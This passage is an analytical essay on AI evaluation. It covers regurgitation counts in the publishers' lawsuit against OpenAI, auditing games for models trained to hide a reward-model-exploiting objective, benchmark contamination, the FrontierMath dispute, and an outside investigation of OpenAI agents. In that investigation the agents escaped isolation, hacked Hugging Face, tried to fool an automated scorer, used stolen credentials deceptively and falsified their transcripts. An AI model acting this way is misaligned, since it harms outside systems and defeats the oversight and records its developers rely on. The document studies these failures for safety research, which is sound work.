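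The real count was close to this example. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. It reports that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million.

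OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The highest is almost the same as OpenAI's figure of 0.00012%. The lowest would amount to less than half a conversation in the sample of 20 million, so the expert who reported it must have used more data or counted differently.

Whether 1.2 per million is a lot depends on the comparison. The publishers say OpenAI has tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in compressed storage, and at this rate every 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 cases. Most conversations are also not about the news. If fewer than 2,000 conversations in the sample were relevant, as OpenAI's figure implies, the 24 cases are at least 1.2% of the relevant ones.

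However, the longest copied passages that OpenAI mentions were only 29 and 43 words. The count covers only verbatim copying, but the publishers also complain about close summaries.

### Prompts nobody typed and chats nobody kept

Logs contain only the prompts that users tried. Experts for both sides ran tests to find out what else the models could reproduce, and OpenAI summarises those tests in the same motion.

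| Who ran the test | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 random works, giving over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of the works' content on average |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of the text of each on average |

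The first result, no cases in 68,000 outputs, rules out only rates above about 44 per million (3 divided by 68,000), with 95% confidence. That limit is more than 35 times the rate in the logs, although the two are not directly comparable because every prompt in the test concerned a publisher's work.

OpenAI calls the publishers' attempts extreme and says no ordinary user would think of the adversarial techniques that even its own expert used. This is a good objection to such tests if the question is how often users receive copies. It does not answer the claim that the models retained parts of the articles, because a test can establish that even if no user ever types the same prompt. A low rate of copies in the logs may also be partly due to OpenAI's filter, so it does not show how much the underlying model memorised.

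Deleted conversations are another problem. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed billions of ChatGPT logs because users had deleted them or turned off chat history. They also say it destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. If people trying to get round a paywall are more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs will understate how common copying is. Suppose users deleted a tenth of all conversations, and copying was ten times as common in those, at 10 per million instead of 1. The true rate would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per million, but the rate in the surviving logs would be only 1, and a larger sample of those logs would not correct the error.

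The publishers say OpenAI deleted more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample and substituted others, then replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10% of the sample, though their figures come to nearer 9%. Random replacements would have made little difference, but the publishers argue that these left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web. The older datasets cannot fill that gap because they contain no such conversations.

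### Evidence gathered by opponents

Neither the publishers nor OpenAI is a neutral evaluator, because both have a stake in whether the court finds widespread copying. Each side chose tests that suited its case, and OpenAI also controlled the records.

Both sides have also tried to keep evidence from the other. In March 2026, more than two years after the Times filed Exhibit J, OpenAI was still asking the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also sought the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool the Times uses internally, and that Wang denied the request because the logs were neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case. According to OpenAI,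 plaintiffs withdrew a key study in autumn 2026 after the company pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

Each side in a lawsuit has good reason to look for the other's mistakes, and a judge can force either side to produce evidence that an ordinary researcher would never see. But the public gets only redacted filings and cannot check either side's count against the logs.

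The publishers want the court to penalize OpenAI for alleged misconduct by barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs include "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have included it if OpenAI had produced them properly. If the judge agreed, that finding would be binding in the case without any measurement, whatever the true rate of regurgitation was.

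No ruling on that motion appears to have been reported by mid-November 2026. On 23 October, the publishers filed a 76-page brief opposing OpenAI's request for a decision without trial (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts. As of 11 November, he had not decided whether training on the articles was fair use (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

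## Training data in the search for a language model's hidden objective

Evaluators can search training data to find out why a model behaves as it does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not admit to, then challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could search the training data found the objective, and the team without that access did not.

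### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often refine a chat model using a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of writing better answers. Marks and colleagues set out to build a model whose general aim was to exploit them.

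Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They followed the same three stages, with some changes to the training methods:

1. They trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for needless decimal places or film recommendations.
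2. They trained it to favour answers that exploited these biases, but left five of the biases out.
3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing, using conversations in which another AI system tried to make it confess.

The finished model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly, and not just a list of habits. Before the third stage, when a user asked about its odd way of writing probabilities, the model attributed it to biases in reward models. After that stage, it answered the same question that it found the format helpful.

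### What the four teams did

Marks and colleagues gave each of four teams up to three days to find the model's hidden objective. Three teams could study the model's weights and search its training data, and the fourth had only black-box access. Between them, the successful teams searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that a person can often label.

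Examining a model's conversations and searching its training data can support each other. In reply to one user, the replicated model wrote that July has "31.0 days". It also ended an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. An evaluator who saw only the conversations might take these for two unrelated quirks. With the training data, the evaluator could search for documents about decimal places or film recommendations. A keyword search finds documents containing the chosen words, while a semantic search ranks documents by similarity of meaning, so it can find relevant ones that use different words. Either might turn up a document that lists both quirks as things reward models score highly.

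A hidden objective inferred from training data would only be a hypothesis, because training data does not determine how a model behaves. To test it, the evaluator could pick another bias from the training documents and ask a question that gives the model a chance to exploit it.

Researchers can also use the model's internals to link quirks that look unrelated. In the replication, one sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model quoted country populations, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward model biases, but it responded to ordinary scientific text too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden objective.

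### Whether the training data was decisive

The experiment cannot show that training data was decisive, even though the only team without it failed. That team also lacked the weights, so the lack of either could explain its failure. Chance could explain it too. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. Access to the weights and access to the data also overlapped, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the planted documents.

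Marks and colleagues then examined individual techniques, this time with people who knew the objective. Two needed neither the data nor the weights. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. In the other, it continues a text about the assistant, such as an unfinished sentence about the cause of its strange behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that the first technique revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts with the second would produce at least one revealing sample about 91% of the time.

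A black-box evaluator could therefore have found a strong clue, but only if the interface allowed such prompts and the evaluator had some idea of what to ask. Both techniques failed almost completely on the replicated model, so an evaluator cannot rely on them.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic considers semantic search of the training data and interpretability tools both key to winning. This is better evidence that the data helped, although the scores may be too high because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents.

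Auditors can sometimes identify a model's hidden behaviour without its training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested AI agents that had no access to the training data. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals did as well. The scoring was lenient, because each agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

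The researchers taught half the models their behaviour through documents describing it, as in the original game, and the other half through example conversations. Across all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. The hardest group had also received stronger training in concealment, so the teaching method does not explain the whole gap. But models taught through documents generally confessed more readily, which suggests that the original game may have been easier than a real audit.

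Some models also leaked their own training data. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When agents had models with this behaviour write users' messages, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents followed this clue and identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on one model and 15 of 16 on another. Black-box access can therefore sometimes give an evaluator part of what the training data would have shown.

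*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) separated data access from model access more directly, though for a different problem. AI companies let customers fine-tune models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. Some customers could use this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers used fine-tuning to make eight harmful models and five harmless ones, then had an AI agent rate the danger of each. The table shows how often audits flagged the harmful models, at two false-alarm rates for the harmless ones.

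| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, queries and a safety test it could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Training data alone was far more useful than queries to the model alone. Many of the harmful models behaved well on standard questions and misbehaved only when a prompt followed a pattern from their training. Reading the data showed an agent which pattern to try, so the data became much more useful once the agent could adapt a safety test to it. Reading the data worked poorly when the harmful examples were rare or looked innocent.

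The detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are fragile because the agent audited harmless models only 100 times with each set of tools, so one false alarm accounted for the whole 1%. One combination of tools had a detection rate of 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at 5%. The agent also had an easier search than an evaluator of a leading model would have, because it knew that any new problem came from one customer's dataset.

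Some flaws may be harder to find without access to a model's internals or data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human teams looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar games to measure interpretability tools, cautions that results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. If a model picks up a flaw because training happened to reward it, there may be no document describing it.

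The evidence supports the claim that evaluators can use training data to choose which tests to run, and that the data is most valuable when a flaw appears only under unusual conditions. This is a narrower claim than the original game seems to support. To find out whether training data matters more than the weights, researchers would need many teams, some with only the data and some with only the weights, to look for a flaw that nobody had written down.

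### Searching for test questions

Evaluators also need training data to judge what a test score means. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring what models can do. If a model's training data included those questions, which researchers call contamination, the model may do well by recalling answers instead of working them out.

Developers usually look for benchmark questions in training data by searching for shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a group of open-source language models, reports a search for 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive words or word fragments. The team converted every such run in the benchmark questions into a short code and checked each training document for a match. It scanned the data against 208 benchmarks and removed the matching documents for the 18 on which it reports results. No more than 0.026% of documents in any part of the data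 matched. The team acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

Suppose a benchmark asks, "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells all but nine. How many are left?" A training document might ask, "Of the 17 sheep on her farm, Maria keeps nine and sells the rest. How many does she still own?" A model that learned the second question could answer the first. But a search for any of the first question's seven eight-word runs would miss the second, because the two do not share even three words in a row. Searching for runs short enough to match would not help much, because it would also flag large numbers of documents that happen to contain "how many".

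Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for examples similar in meaning to benchmark test questions. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger first-stage dataset, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test question, they took the closest matches and had a language model judge whether learning to solve each training example would be enough to solve the test question.

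The researchers found at least one such match for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. They then tried several standard filters on the matching pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (used for GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared run of 13 words (used for GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
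| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The search also found that at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results, appeared word for word in one of Olmo's training datasets. The team has since fixed the mistake. Outsiders found it only because the data was public, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo is worse than models whose data nobody can check.

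To measure the effect on scores, the researchers used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no matches in the Olmo data they searched. They split its 250 questions in half and wrote four variants of each question in one half. They then trained three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or a mixture of 9,500 ordinary examples and the 500 variants. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the benchmark, whose questions they had not seen in any form.

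For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model, trained on ordinary examples, got worse, falling from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The contaminated model finished at about 62%, only five points above the clean model's earlier score. Variants of benchmark questions may also have made up a larger share of the training data than is typical. The researchers gave each question as many variants as they estimate an MBPP question has in real data, but one example in real data can match several questions.

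A higher score after such training can reflect a real gain in ability. Training on variants of MBPP questions also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something about programming in general. Training on variants of MuSR questions did not raise its score on a comparison benchmark, but that benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance. Contamination makes it uncertain how much of a score reflects general ability, but it does not show that the ability is absent.

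### Testing models on new and unsolved problems

Most developers do not publish their training data, so evaluators often write questions that are too new to be in it. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics between 2 and 5 October, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. First Proof published the problems and solutions on 14 October, so they are not a fresh test for models trained after that date. It plans a new set for January 2027.

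Unsolved problems offer stronger protection because there is no answer to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and required models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, reported in October that, according to published dates, the training data of every model it had tested ended before anyone had solved any of the problems. This protection will weaken as developers train new models on data that includes the solutions.

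Both approaches have drawbacks. Ten problems are too few to measure small differences between systems, and unsolved problems give little information about models that cannot solve any of them. An evaluator who wants a large test that lasts for years has to keep the questions secret, even from the companies whose models it measures.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI soon reported a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025, a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the company's funding of the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed only Epoch would use their work.

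Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the statement, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Epoch also said it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and admitted it should have been more open with its contributors.

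Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. It could compare several versions of a model on the test and release the one that scored highest, or collect training material on the same topics. Neither practice would put test questions in the training data, so even an evaluator with full access to that data might not detect either one.

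As a safeguard, Epoch AI compared scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on problems whose solutions it did not have. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which cover two models OpenAI has since replaced. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
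|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI's access gave it no advantage. Epoch held back only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the data are consistent with either a large advantage for OpenAI or none. The gaps in Tier 4 run in the opposite direction, perhaps because the problems Epoch held back were easier. A fairer check would give the same problems to models from a company that had seen none of them. If those models showed the same gaps, the difficulty of the problems would explain the results better than OpenAI's access would.

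The held-back problems in Tiers 1–3 were not fully secret either, because OpenAI had the questions but not the solutions. Published work can also help a model solve a secret problem. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

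Secrecy also makes a test harder to check, since few people can see the questions and look for mistakes. In June 2026, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the revised benchmark.

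## The investigation of OpenAI's agents with records but not the main model

Marks and colleagues planted the flaw in their model themselves, and every team could at least prompt it. After a real incident, evaluators may have to explain what a model did without being able to run it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack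 on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they had agreed to answer:

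- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

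OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system agents were using to pass messages, and it said this erased everything they had written there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each a step-by-step record of what one agent reasoned, wrote and did. They also obtained 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

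The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed them to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private report to the company, and they paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

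### What the records revealed

In July, the public account was that some OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a benchmark", as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* put it. OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, after the investigators' first visit. The investigators had also arrived expecting something much smaller. Cotra recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that they had thought perhaps three models were involved.

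The records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of two models. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Of the 533 agents that were established on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined.

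The records also changed the explanation of the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their later work was an attempt to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so they could have submitted their flags at once and passed.

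To study motives, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled information about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The July account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and in many cases found the two motives hard to separate.

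Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI let the investigators say that it had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, but not exactly how many, so readers can't calculate the exact share that used the board. It would be about 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1.5% if it launched 80,000. Most agents never found the board, so even the exact share would not show how many would have joined if they had all found it.

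### Experiments that needed the model

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the deactivation was permanent, according to a reporter's notes quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Deactivating a model that had just broken into another company was a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments that could have tested why the model behaved as it did.

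Impossible tasks are the leading explanation. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. According to Forlini, OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. The association is strong, but agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer, giving them more time to find the board. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could give the same model possible and impossible tasks with the same time limit.

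Another possibility is that being told to hack made the agents more willing to attack other targets. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators had found no particular evidence for this. OpenAI had also described an agent that broke out of its test environment while working on an impossible biology task. This weakens the idea that hacking tasks are necessary for such behaviour, but one case is not enough to tell whether they make it more likely. Cotra said that finding out would require running the whole set-up again with different impossible tasks.

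OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified weakness and said that they would fail if they used another method. The transcripts cover only these instructions, so they also do not show whether the agents would have behaved differently if OpenAI had told them to stop and report an impossible task. One agent considered raising the alarm but did not, because it saw no user to notify. An evaluator with the model could add an address for reports to the instructions and count how many agents used it.

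A changed instruction might also have made the agents' behavior worse. The agents gave little thought to deceiving people, which Cotra considered one of the most reassuring findings. But she suspected this was because they had read about an automated scorer. If they had read that humans checked the transcripts, she thought, they would probably have made equally ambitious plans to get past the humans. Testing this guess would require access to the model.

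Even with access to the model, such experiments would be expensive. The agents recruited and influenced each other, so the 700 attackers are closer to a single observation of one large group than to 700 independent pieces of evidence that the model tends to attack. An evaluator would need to run many separate groups, some with the old instructions and some with the new, and compare how often an attack began. Asking a single copy what it would do would be much cheaper but would leave out the group's influence.

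The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Experiments with Sol could show how it responds to different instructions, but the results might not apply to the research model. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have followed orders on the board because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain situations, but investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

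### Can evaluators trust a transcript?

OpenAI's agents had a reason to change the record of their own actions and some ability to do it. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found passages that agents had falsified. By contrast, defendants scored by COMPAS could not change the county's arrest records, and patients could not change the hospital's laboratory results.

All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators knew about, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind before producing a falsification good enough to escape notice, and they found no such attempts. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the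 same imperfect search.

The transcripts are still useful evidence, partly because the investigators could check them against the message board. If a message appears both in the sending agent's transcript and on the board, an error in one record is unlikely to explain both. The agents also seemed uninterested in falsifying their written reasoning, and often described what they were doing in it. But written reasoning does not fully explain what causes a model's behaviour. An agent that wrote about fooling the scorer might have joined the attack anyway because so many others were doing so.

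OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they could not rule it out. The copy also does not cover the other places where agents communicated.

Some of the record was missing for ordinary technical reasons. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some appeared to end early. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why, or what those agents would have done next.

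The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when each action happened from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to show when the attack grew, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, especially near the start or end of a transcript.

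### How OpenAI's choice of transcripts affected the findings

OpenAI chose which transcripts to hand over, and its first selection covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Share of board activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the break-in | Unknown at the time |
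| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | As before | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | A search for agents that had used the main board | Just over 90% |

The investigators discovered the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 in a more thorough search. The sample was too small to give a precise figure, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because the search had missed some matches.

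After the third visit, the investigators traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and identified the likely author of six more. They concluded that agents in their dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With 99 of 100 messages attributed, the true share could be anywhere from about 94.5% to almost 100%, so the claim is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The check would also miss any agent that took part in the attack but never posted on the main board.

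The larger set of transcripts changed the findings and made them more certain. After two visits, the investigators knew that agents gave each other orders, but could not tell whether this had any effect or was what Cotra called "weird play-acting". With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it through the others that worked on it. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

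The investigators might never have received the larger set. On 3 August, they proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but said they were willing to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it because collecting everything would take much longer. It offered a fuller set only after the tracing exercise showed how much was missing. An evaluator without the message board would have had no independent list of activity to check the transcripts against.

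### A participant in the attack read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were that long. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, search for particular behaviour and write summaries. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

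The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could properly check. In one early draft, a reader missed a large amount of data needed for a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how the investigators worded a search. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser definitions had put the figure at around 50%.

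Some mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the action.

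Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if Sol had been trying to keep the most worrying material from them, "our methodology was completely not robust to that." This matters most for the reassuring findings. If Sol reports that an agent planned something, a person can check that passage in the transcript, but confirming that there was no serious attempt to deceive humans would mean rereading everything. Evaluators could reduce this risk by having models from several developers search the same records and examining the cases where they disagree.

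### Too narrow, or a good precedent?

Critics thought the terms excluded the most important events. OpenAI's report describes agents gaining full administrative control of one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, just after the agreed period. The investigators could not examine that break-in or check OpenAI's account of it. They also could not look for similar behaviour before the test, although later disclosures suggest there was some. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had carried out an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, described agents taking over an old German-language wiki, also in May, and using it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

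Critics also questioned whether an investigation was independent if the company set the dates, supplied the records, provided the model that read them and could redact the result. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected how they drafted and redacted the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

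They nevertheless say the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice when the data was inadequate. The results support their view. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew, but learned far more from the outsiders' account of how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president (Painter, 2026) also used the incident to inform lawmakers, telling a subcommittee in September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done.

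The investigators succeeded within the agreed dates, but the complaint about scope still stands because better access to that period could not reveal what happened outside it. OpenAI has since made longer-term agreements with outside evaluators, but it entered this investigation voluntarily and could have ended it after the first two days. Cotra pointed out that no authority requires AI companies to track and report such incidents. Some critics want the law to require an outside investigation after any serious incident, with investigators as independent as those who examine air crashes in the United States.

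## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and worked from records the company chose. An embedded evaluator stays for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing such evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and wanted outsiders to be able to confirm that it had. Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" too. The arrangements the two companies later announced differ considerably.

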